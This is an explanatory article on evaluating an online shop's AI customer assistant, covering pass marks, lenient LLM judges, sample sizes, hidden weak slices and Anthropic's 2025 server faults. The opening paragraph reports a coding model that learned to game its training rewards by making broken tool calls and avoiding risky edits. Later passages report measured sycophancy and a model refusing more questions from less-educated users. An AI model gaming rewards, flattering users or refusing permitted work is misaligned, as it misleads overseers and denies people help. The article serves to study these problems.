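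Training on these signals also taught Cursor's model to score well without helping users. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems, the second by monitoring how often the model edited code. A team that reads its metrics but doesn't train on them is less likely to have this problem, but developers who keep adjusting an assistant's instructions to raise one score can cause it more slowly.

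### Estimating satisfaction for every conversation

Because so few people give ratings, a team can try to estimate satisfaction for everyone else. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Alibaba that scores whole conversations from 1 to 5. A language model processes each conversation twice, once with a positive assessment attached and once with a negative one. The method takes the difference between the model's internal numerical states in the two runs, and a statistical model converts it into a score.

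The researchers fitted the statistical model to 700 conversations that experts had scored. BoRP's agreement with the experts was 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the best LLM judge tested, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BoRP costs about $4 per 100,000 conversations, so the shop could score a week's traffic for 40 cents. Scoring every conversation also avoids the bias of relying on users who choose to click, and finer scores make it easier to detect small differences in an A/B test.

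BoRP predicts what an expert who wasn't the user would think after reading the conversation. An expert reading the T-shirt conversation would see a polite agent and a happy customer, just as GAUGE's panel did. Sun and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well on single exchanges in which the user gives no feedback. A customer who believes a wrong answer and leaves produces that kind of conversation.

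### What to ask customers and what to check

Customers know their own experience best, so the shop should ask them whether a reply was clear, whether the assistant seemed to care about the broken parcel, and how much effort the conversation took. If two versions of the assistant solve the same problems equally often, customers' preference is a good reason to choose one over the other.

The shop's database records whether the assistant issued a refund or changed the right order, and staff can check whether it stated the returns policy correctly. Customers' ratings are a poor substitute for either check, and they can favor a wrong answer over a correct one. Someone who asks to return worn shoes after six months may give a thumbs-down to a correct refusal and a thumbs-up to a promise of a refund that the shop won't pay. Developers who tune the assistant for approval could teach it to make such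 promises.

Some outcomes become clear only later, and the customer may be the only person who knows them. The shop can ask a week after the conversation whether the replacement arrived in time. Few customers will respond, but their answers would be more useful than an immediate thumbs-up for judging whether the assistant gave good advice about delivery, because by then they would know what happened.

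Personal advice can't be checked against a database and often has no agreed right answer, so a team has to test directly for the behavior it wants to avoid. Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance from Claude. The criteria included whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A classifier can make mistakes, but a team can compare its labels with those of human readers, and the model gets no credit for flattery that users enjoy.

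The shop will learn most from collecting both a rating and an outcome for the same conversations. If customers are unhappy even though the assistant solved their problem, the developers should look at its tone, how much effort it required from customers, or the shop's policy. Staff can also find cases where the assistant failed but the customer was happy, and correct the order before the wrong shirt arrives.

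## Is the pass mark strict enough?

A grader that measures the right things will still let bad answers through if its pass mark is too low. The shop's original eval had two pass marks, 0.7 for each case and 90% for the whole eval. If the shop also grades completeness and tone, it needs a pass mark for each criterion and a rule for combining them.

### Averages that excuse a fatal weakness

Suppose staff score a reply from 1 to 5 on five criteria. It gets 5 for clarity, tone, length and layout, but 1 for accuracy, because it gives the wrong deadline for a refund. The average is

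(5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 5 = 4.2

If a case passes at 4, this reply passes. More criteria make the problem worse, since nine perfect scores and a 1 average 4.6.

The shop could instead set a minimum for each criterion, such as 4 for accuracy and 3 for everything else. GitHub set a similar minimum when it limited how many real keys its system could miss. The guide on hamel.dev recommends replacing 1-to-5 scales with yes-or-no checks, partly because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4. A case then passes only if it passes every check.

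That rule gets stricter as a team adds checks. If each of five checks wrongly fails 2% of good answers, and the errors are independent, about 10% of good answers will fail at least one. The shop should therefore require answers to pass only the checks that every acceptable answer must pass. It might require an answer to state the right refund deadline and report a curt tone separately.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how well extra points can make up for a serious omission. An LLM judge scored answers to 300 medical cases against checklists, and software added up the weighted results. Deleting the most important advice from an answer lowered its score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Mentioning an extra item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points.

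The researchers then trained a small model to maximize such scores. Its score on a medical benchmark's checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. They also grouped the same checklist items so that an answer earned credit only by satisfying a whole group, which recovered about a third of the loss. The shop doesn't train on its scores, so it should expect a smaller effect. But the test with deleted advice involved no training, so it applies directly to an eval that adds up points.

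### Choosing a pass mark from labeled answers

The shop can choose a better pass mark for individual cases by checking which answers each mark would accept. Staff label 100 good answers and 100 bad ones without seeing the judge's scores. The team then counts the errors at each mark and estimates what they would cost over 1,000 new answers, of which it expects 105 to be bad.

| Pass mark | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if accepting a bad answer costs 10 |
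|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 75% | 1% | 88 | 796 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 2% | 81 | 648 |
| 0.8 | 35% | 6% | 90 | 421 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 15% | 155 | 344 |
| 1.0 | 15% | 40% | 374 | 516 |

Plotting bad answers accepted against good answers rejected at different pass marks gives a curve. A stricter mark accepts fewer bad answers but rejects more good ones. Choosing the best mark therefore requires knowing how harmful each kind of error is, which the curve doesn't show.

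If rejecting a good answer does as much harm as accepting a bad one, the shop's current mark of 0.7 causes the least harm overall, because good answers are so much more common that rejecting even a few percent of them adds up. But a rejected good answer may take a developer only a few minutes to reread, while an accepted bad one can hide a fault that reaches customers every week. If accepting a bad answer does ten times as much harm, the shop should choose 0.9.

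*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the mark that maximizes Youden's J, which is the share of good answers accepted minus the share of bad answers accepted. Here that mark is also 0.9. J gives the two error rates equal weight, so with 895 good answers for every 105 bad ones, using it means treating the acceptance of a bad answer as about 8.5 times as bad as the rejection of a good one. A team that uses J should check whether it agrees with that ratio.

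To avoid the winner's curse, the team should check its chosen pass mark on labeled answers it didn't use to pick the mark. A stricter mark also can't make up for using the wrong metric. Even at a mark of 1.0, the judge accepts 15% of bad answers, including replies like the one about the broken parcel, whose few claims were all supported.

### Correcting for a lenient judge

A judge's mistakes also distort the pass rate for the whole eval. If s is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f is the share of bad answers that it passes, then

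observed rate = (true rate × s) + ((1 − true rate) × f)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

At a mark of 0.7, the shop's judge passes 98% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. Its observed rate of 94% corresponds to a true rate of

(0.94 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60) = 0.895

The assistant therefore gives good answers to 89.5% of the questions, just below the 90% target.

Language models can be lenient judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested leading models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback.

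The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and added a confidence interval that accounts for chance in both the test cases and the human labels. Its approximate variance is

Var = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

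Here p is the observed rate on n test cases, θ is the corrected rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labeled good and bad answers. The main problem for the shop is the small denominator, because dividing by 0.38 makes an error in the observed rate about 2.6 times as large. With 200 test cases and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes a small-sample adjustment, runs from about 77% to 100%, so the shop can't tell whether it meets its target.

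If staff used the same 200 labels to grade a random sample of answers directly, the interval would be only about 4 points on either side. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from using all the labels for direct human grading. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

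The correction would still save work if the shop could label answers once and reuse the judge's error rates for every new version. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the share of good answers changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. But Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a judge's error rates can differ greatly depending on which model it is judging. On a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. Correcting both scores with shared error rates put the better model 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded any lead. The uncorrected scores put it 13 points behind, so the correction made the comparison worse.

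The same thing could happen if the shop's new assistant writes more convincing bad answers. Suppose its true rate falls to 87%, but the judge now passes 70% of its bad answers. The observed rate barely changes, at 94.4%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 90.4%. The shop would conclude that the assistant had improved and now met the target.

Labeling a new sample for each version avoids this mistake, though it costs more. Fiedler had the most success with PPI++, which starts from the average human grade on a labeled sample and uses the judge's scores only to adjust it. Fiedler also reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction. On the biology questions, PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about 15 points, so it can't fully correct for a poor judge either.

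A team can also apply the correction to the pass mark for the whole eval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the permitted failure rate for the judge's errors before testing whether a system meets it. For the shop, a true pass rate of 90% would produce an observed pass rate of 0.60 + (0.38 × 0.90), or 94.2%. The pass mark should be at least that high, before any allowance for chance.

The formula fails if the eval passes everything, because s and f are then equal and the denominator is zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent whose release check passed all 100 conversations in a test batch, although human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge had noted suspected bugs in 125, but the release check never used the judge's quality scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed,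 gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so changing the judge's pass mark would have had no effect.

### How many cases does it take?

Chance affects the score even if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose the old assistant passes 94% of 200 cases and the new one passes 90% of another 200. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.94 × 0.06/200 + 0.90 × 0.10/200) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1, so chance could explain the whole difference.

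To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 94% to 91%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.94 × 0.06) + (0.91 × 0.09)] / 0.03²

or about 1,200 cases per run. The fall would mean 300 more bad answers per 10,000. Teams do miss changes of about this size, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's evals were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in the quality of Claude Code.

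Testing both versions on the same cases can greatly reduce the number needed. Some questions are harder than others, and a paired comparison removes much of that variation because it uses only the cases where the two versions get different results. If 4% of cases change from pass to fail and 1% change from fail to pass, the shop needs about 430 cases to detect the 3-point fall.

Tracking which cases changed can also make a small eval more informative. Suppose the score on the same 200 cases falls from 188 passes to 180. If nine cases newly fail and one newly passes, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If 16 newly fail and eight newly pass, the score falls by the same amount, but the probability is about 15%. The team can't distinguish these situations if it keeps only the two overall scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the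 reduction in variance from comparing versions case by case "free", since the team has to run both versions anyway.

Generating several answers to each question helps too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated the variation between answers to the same question from the variation due to the choice of questions. On 164 programming problems, two typical models with scores near 50% had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question reduced that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. But repeated answers don't make up for too few kinds of question, so 200 questions answered ten times aren't equivalent to 2,000 questions.

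Similar cases cause the same difficulty. If the shop's 200 cases are 40 questions, each worded five ways, a problem with one question may cause five failures. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one reading benchmark three times as large. Many published comparisons don't account for such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. When *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks weren't statistically significant.

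### Why "no significant regression" is a lenient rule

Many teams release a new version if its score hasn't fallen by a statistically significant amount. This rule gets easier to pass as the eval gets smaller. With 50 separate cases per version, a fall from 94% to 84% wouldn't be significant, so a team could release a much worse assistant because it had tested so few cases.

A stricter rule requires evidence that any fall is small enough to accept. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If D is the measured change in score, SE its standard error, and ε the largest fall that the team will tolerate, the two rules are

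no significant regression: D + 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε

non-inferiority: D − 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε

The first rule allows a release if the true change could plausibly be acceptable. The second allows it only if an unacceptable change is implausible. More uncertainty makes the first easier to satisfy and the second harder.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) calculated how much the choice of rule matters in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In their example, scores run from 0 to 1 and an update lowers the true score by 0.20, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. The lenient rule releases this harmful update 55.8% of the time, and the strict rule does so less than 0.1% of the time. They also simulated testing an update on 512 cases when its true fall was only slightly larger than the tolerance. The lenient rule released it in 92.7% of trials and the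 strict rule in 2.9%.

### When strict marks do harm

Strict pass marks block some good releases. Suppose the shop tolerates a fall of 2 points and compares two equally good versions on the same 200 cases. If 5% of results change, half in each direction, the lower limit for the change is a fall of 2.6 points, which exceeds the tolerance, so the shop has to reject the new version. It would need about 770 cases for an equally good version to pass 80% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a public dataset of digits, their strict rule kept the old model in every run because the test had too few cases, even when further training had improved average accuracy.

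Manufacturing has the same trade-off. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) found that stronger protection against approving bad manufacturing processes led to more rejections of good ones, especially those close to the required standard. Delaying a better assistant also hurts customers, who keep getting the old one's mistakes.

Too many false alarms can also lead developers to ignore failures. At a case pass mark of 0.9, the shop's judge would reject 218 of every 1,000 answers, and 134 of those would be good. If six in ten reported failures are false alarms, developers may stop reading them, and the stricter mark would then catch fewer faults than the table suggests. Staff could review rejected answers before they count against a release. Developers could also improve the judge, which can reduce both kinds of error at once.

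The shop can also reserve automatic blocking for serious failures. hamel.dev suggests reporting one pass rate for checks that should stop a release and another for problems the team can tolerate. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system with two marks for evidence coverage, which concerns whether answers support their claims. The target was 80%, but the system ordered a return to the previous version only below 56%. It did so twice, when coverage fell to 50%.

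Some results justify neither a release nor a rejection. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), for example, the confidence interval for a change on a 5-point scale ran from −0.63 to +0.05, and the tolerance was 0.25. The paper describes this result as no regression detected, with equivalence not established. If the shop got a similar result, it could run more cases. If the new assistant had passed every check on dangerous answers, such as advice about overheated batteries, the shop could instead release it to a small share of customers.

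## Which users can an average hide?

Even if the shop's cases match its traffic and its grader makes no mistakes, the eval can pass while the assistant fails a small group of customers badly, because that group has little effect on the average.

In a later version of the assistant, German-speaking customers make up 4% of traffic and get good answers half the time. Everyone else gets good answers 97% of the time. The overall pass rate is

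(0.04 × 0.50) + (0.96 × 0.97) = 0.951

About 95% of the 10,000 weekly conversations pass, well above the 90% target. But about 200 of the 400 conversations with German speakers fail, compared with about 288 of the other 9,600. German speakers are 4% of customers but have 41% of the failed conversations.

If users who write in German also used to get good answers 97% of the time, the average has fallen by less than two points, and chance could easily produce a drop that size between two runs of 200 cases. About eight of the 200 cases in a run would be in German, and about four of those would fail, out of roughly ten failures overall. Anyone who looked at the eight cases separately would see a problem, because at the old pass rate the chance of four or more failures in eight is about 1 in 20,000.

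Researchers call a subset of cases or users that share a feature, such as a language or a type of request, a slice.

### Failures per answer and per person

A pass rate per answer can also understate how many people have a bad experience. If 2% of answers are bad, failures are independent, and a user gets 30 answers in a long session, the probability of at least one bad answer is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

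Failures often aren't independent, which changes who is affected. Suppose 1,000 users get 30 answers each, and 600 of the 30,000 answers are bad.

| | Failures fall independently | Failures fall on the same 40 users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass rate per answer | 98% | 98% |
| Users with at least one bad answer | about 455 | 40 |
| Bad answers per affected user | 1.3 | 15 |

When failures are independent, almost half of the users see something go wrong, but most of them see it only once and may not bother to report it. When failures cluster, 40 users find the product unusable and the other 960 have nothing to complain about. The team then gets complaints from fewer but angrier users, and a developer who tries the product will probably see nothing wrong.

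Failures often cluster because the same input tends to cause the same mistake. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several simple math problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when two-sevenths of the balls were blue. The models were small and the problems artificial, but a customer whose address or order history triggers a fault will similarly run into it on every visit. Faults outside the model can cluster too, as when Anthropic's systems repeatedly misrouted some users' requests in 2025.

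Two systems with the same success rate can differ greatly for someone who repeats one kind of task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents that used a command line with agents that used a web interface. With GPT-5.4, the two had similar success rates, but the chance of completing every sampled instance of a task was 45.5% for the command-line agent and 15.2% for the web agent. With two Claude models, the web agent was more consistent.

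Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a claim about reliability should state which users it covers and whether it counts failures per response, per task or per conversation. Answers to the same user are also related, as are answers to reworded versions of one question, so the shop would learn less from 30 answers to each of seven customers than from one answer to each of 210.

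*Meaningful Availability* (2020) describes a metric Google has used for its office software, which models the availability users perceive and distinguishes many short outages from a few long ones. A team that runs an AI assistant could similarly report the share of users who got at least one bad answer in a month, and the share who got five or more.

### Which groups get worse answers?

The most extensive recent evidence concerns language. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on tasks in simulated phone apps, such as email and calendars, in English and ten other languages. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7% to 73.6%, and GPT-5.4 from 68.4% to 58.5%.

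The researchers translated the tasks by machine, and they estimated that for Claude, translation errors accounted for 35% of the gap, grading errors for 10%, and the agent's own mistakes for 55%. Some mistakes had a clear linguistic cause. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian often leave out the articles and plural markings that English uses, and without these cues agents took actions that nobody had asked for. Using a larger model may not solve the problem. Across four models from one family, the largest scored highest but also had the widest gap.

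The affected languages vary between products. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) ran 4,500 calls with voice agents in *τ-Multilingual*. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower than English in Mandarin and 14.7 lower in Korean. But Hindi was among the weakest languages in the phone-app tasks, so the shop can't use either study to predict how its assistant will do in German.

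A test that translates only the customer's messages may also understate how often an agent fails in other languages. *SEATauBench* (2026) tested agents in five Southeast Asian languages and found that success generally declined as researchers translated more of the system around the conversation, such as its tool descriptions. A shop with German help pages and product names should include them in the test.

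Asking questions in a different language doesn't always lower a model's average score. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English, and their averages ranged from 0.2 points higher in Persian to 2.5 points higher in English. Yet each model answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one language. Models can also change their answers when asked twice in the same language, so language may not explain all of these differences. Still, equal averages don't mean that an English speaker and a Persian speaker will get the same answer to the same question.

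An agent's success rate can vary with the user's dialect of English. In the retail experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was about 19 percentage points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part. Differences between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria weren't statistically significant. The agent was GPT-4o, and newer models may do better.

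*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and rewrote them in other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on one benchmark and 7 to 20 on another. Using only questions that a model got right exaggerates the drop, because some of those answers were lucky. The tests also included small, older models.

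The effect of less fluent English seems to be smaller. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of fluency and gave a sample to 34 models. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling, raised an LLM judge's rating of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. The rating would drop more for someone who struggles with several aspects. Responses from a model ten times as large were rated about 0.21 points higher. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters.

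Evidence about education is harder to apply to real products. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short description of the user before each multiple-choice question. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the description suggested little education or limited English. Claude Opus, one of the three, refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a description. But few people introduce themselves this way, and the researchers acknowledge that some descriptions were caricatures.

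Ordinary conversations give a model weaker clues about a user's background than descriptions do. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that models were poor at inferring that background from one earlier conversation, and that the resulting advice differed very little between social groups. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better. An assistant that stores facts about its users might behave more like the models that received descriptions.

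Differences between types of request can be larger than any of these. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find codes in documents full of tables. The model answered 64% of the questions correctly overall, but it failed on 7.5% of those that took one lookup to get from a project to its code and 65% of those that took three. A customer who asks only three-lookup questions would get much worse results than the average.

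### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem in systems that read X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, they used the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognized subsets, some of which a model may handle much worse.

One of their examples is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can be fatal without treatment. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. The researchers examined a model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of giving a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

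A radiologist who looked at the missed cases noticed that many had no chest drain. The team then labeled the test images for drains and found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the overall AUC mainly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, and it hid the model's weaker performance on untreated patients, who most needed help.

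Another model found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to evaluate each relevant subset separately and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration treats such results as an important requirement for approval.

### How to find a slice

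The easiest method is to break results down by information the team already records. The shop could compare pass rates by language, country, device, type of request and length of conversation, which would reveal the problem with German immediately. This method can't reveal a problem linked to something nobody recorded. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) demonstrated this by adding two artificial marks to medical images and labeling only one. Comparing images with and without the labeled mark showed a gap in performance but missed a much larger one caused by the other mark.

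Reading through failed cases can reveal features that aren't in the records, as it did when the radiologist noticed the chest drains. GitHub reviewed its scanner's mistakes and grouped them by likely source: the model, its instructions, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset or a wrong label. The shop's staff would soon notice how many failed conversations were in German. They should also check how common a feature is among successful conversations. If 30% of failures concern returns and so do 30% of successes, returns aren't a weak point. Readers can also miss a rare slice because they see too few examples to recognize a pattern.

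Automatic slice discovery can search more cases. The software represents each conversation as a list of numbers, groups similar conversations, and flags groups with many failures. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods searched recorded attributes, while later ones such as Spotlight and Domino look for clusters in a model's learned representations. A person still has to work out what the cases in each cluster have in common.

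Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried simple clustering on their X-rays. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that would have been a useful clue. On a second dataset, the clusters barely separated images with surgical hardware from those without it.

A good representation leaves out details that seem irrelevant, which is part of the difficulty. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore such details, even though they may cause the errors. The shop could have this problem if its software places a German question beside its English translation because they mean the same thing. The German failures would then be spread over many clusters, and no cluster would stand out.

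A person can guide the search for groups of errors without labeling every case. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which errors a person should check, often the ones it was least certain about. They tested this method on known groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, and it achieved competitive accuracy on several groups with 2% to 10% of the labels. Groups that nobody has defined in advance may be harder to find.

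### Is the slice bad, or just unlucky?

A team that examines enough slices will find a bad one by chance. Suppose the assistant fails 5% of the time for everyone, and the shop divides its 200 cases into 25 groups of eight. There is about a 77% chance that at least one group will have two or more failures, a rate of at least 25%. The developers could spend a week trying to explain a result that arose by chance.

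Repantis and colleagues' method, JANUS, guards against this in four steps.

1. The team lists the properties it will examine before looking at the errors, and divides its cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. In the discovery set, it compares the error rates of cases with and without each property.
3. It shuffles the labels for these properties among the cases and repeats the comparison. The shuffled properties, called decoys, show how large a difference chance can produce.
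4. It reports a property only if the difference exceeds a threshold based on the decoys, then appears again in the holdout set in the same direction and by at least 10 points.

To choose the threshold, the team estimates what share of the selected properties are false findings:

estimated false share = (L/K) × D / R

Suppose the shop examines L = 25 real properties and K = 200 decoys, and D = 4 decoys exceed a threshold. The shop should then expect about 25 × 4/200 = 0.5 real properties to exceed it by chance. If R = 5 real properties exceed it, the estimated false share is 0.5/5 = 10%, which is the limit that JANUS uses.

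Checking results on the holdout set removes many false findings. In simulations with 41 properties and no real patterns, JANUS selected at least one property 23.0% of the time, but confirmed one on the holdout set only 8.5% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many properties, did better, confirming one only 1.4% of the time. The decoys are easy to understand but have no clear advantage over standard methods.

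JANUS also misses most moderate problems in small samples. With 115 to 160 cases, it confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points in fewer than 10% of simulations. Finding no bad slice in a 200-case eval is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Teams usually set a minimum size for each slice, because the pass rate on a handful of cases can vary widely by chance. A minimum of 30 would exclude the shop's eight German cases, even though they contain a real problem. When a small slice looks suspicious, the shop should collect more cases. It has 400 conversations with German speakers each week, so it could draw 30 new ones and decide in advance that four or more failures will confirm the problem. If the true pass rate were still 97%, four or more failures would occur only about 1% of the time. If it were 50%, they would be almost certain.

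The shop can then report the pass rate of its worst slice, 50%, alongside the average of 95.1%. It should calculate the worst slice's rate from the new cases, because the lowest of many results is usually low partly through bad luck. If it adds extra German cases to the eval, it has to reweight them when calculating the average.

Using the worst slice to block releases requires more care. Suppose the shop tests 25 slices, with 30 separate cases in each, and blocks a release if any slice has four or more failures. Even if every slice has a true pass rate of 97%, the rule will block about one release in four. If the shop retests any failing slice on 30 new cases and blocks the release only if that slice fails again, it will block less than 1% of such releases. But a slice with a true pass rate of 90% would then go undetected about seven times in eight. To catch problems of that size without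 blocking many good releases, the shop needs more cases in each slice.

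## What can fail outside the model?

An eval can also pass because it tests a different system from the one customers use. The simplest way to run the shop's 200 questions is with a program that sends each one to the model through the provider's API, which accepts requests from other programs. The program adds the assistant's instructions and perhaps some passages from the help pages, then grades the text the model returns. This is cheap and easy to repeat.

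A customer's question passes through a lot of software besides the model. The shop's app adds earlier messages and any facts stored about the customer, and may shorten them to fit a limit. The provider's systems choose one of many servers to run the model. Other software picks each word from the model's probabilities, carries out tool calls, and stops the answer if it gets too long. The app then displays the result. Any of these steps can spoil an otherwise correct answer, and an eval that skips a step can't reveal a fault in that step.

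Large AI companies have such faults too. OpenAI's *Elevated errors with GPT-6 conversations on paid ChatGPT plans* (2026) reports intermittent errors in November, and OpenAI's *Increased latency for Codex compaction for a subset of users* (2026) reports extra delays in its coding agent in June. Status notices like these contain little about causes, but Anthropic has published two detailed investigations.

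### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and offers them through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could accept much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people using the coding agent Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

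Some users had the problem repeatedly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that the server that answered a user's first request was likely to get the follow-ups too. A user who got a poor answer and rephrased the question would probably reach the same wrong server, while a colleague with a similar task might see nothing unusual all day.

The error was also much rarer on other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A developer who tested Claude through Google's cloud could have run thousands of questions without encountering it. Anthropic released a fix on September 4 that reached its own platforms and Google's by September 16.

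The second fault corrupted the output. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, and software then picks a token. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Opus 4.1 was affected for 56.5 hours, according to a status notice quoted by Willison in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Sonnet 4 was affected until Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

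The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list, because two steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first. They added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 after rewriting the code in a way they believed fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which made the approximate method sometimes return completely wrong tokens.

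This bug was especially hard to reproduce because it depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug, and then for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the bug in that model.

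### Why Anthropic's evals missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evals, had engineers try the system, and gave new versions to a small group first. It concluded that its evals had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If a corrupted token breaks a line of code, for example, an agent may see the error when it runs the program and correct the line. A test that checks only the finished program will then pass, but the user still has to wait for the repair and may have seen the corrupted output.

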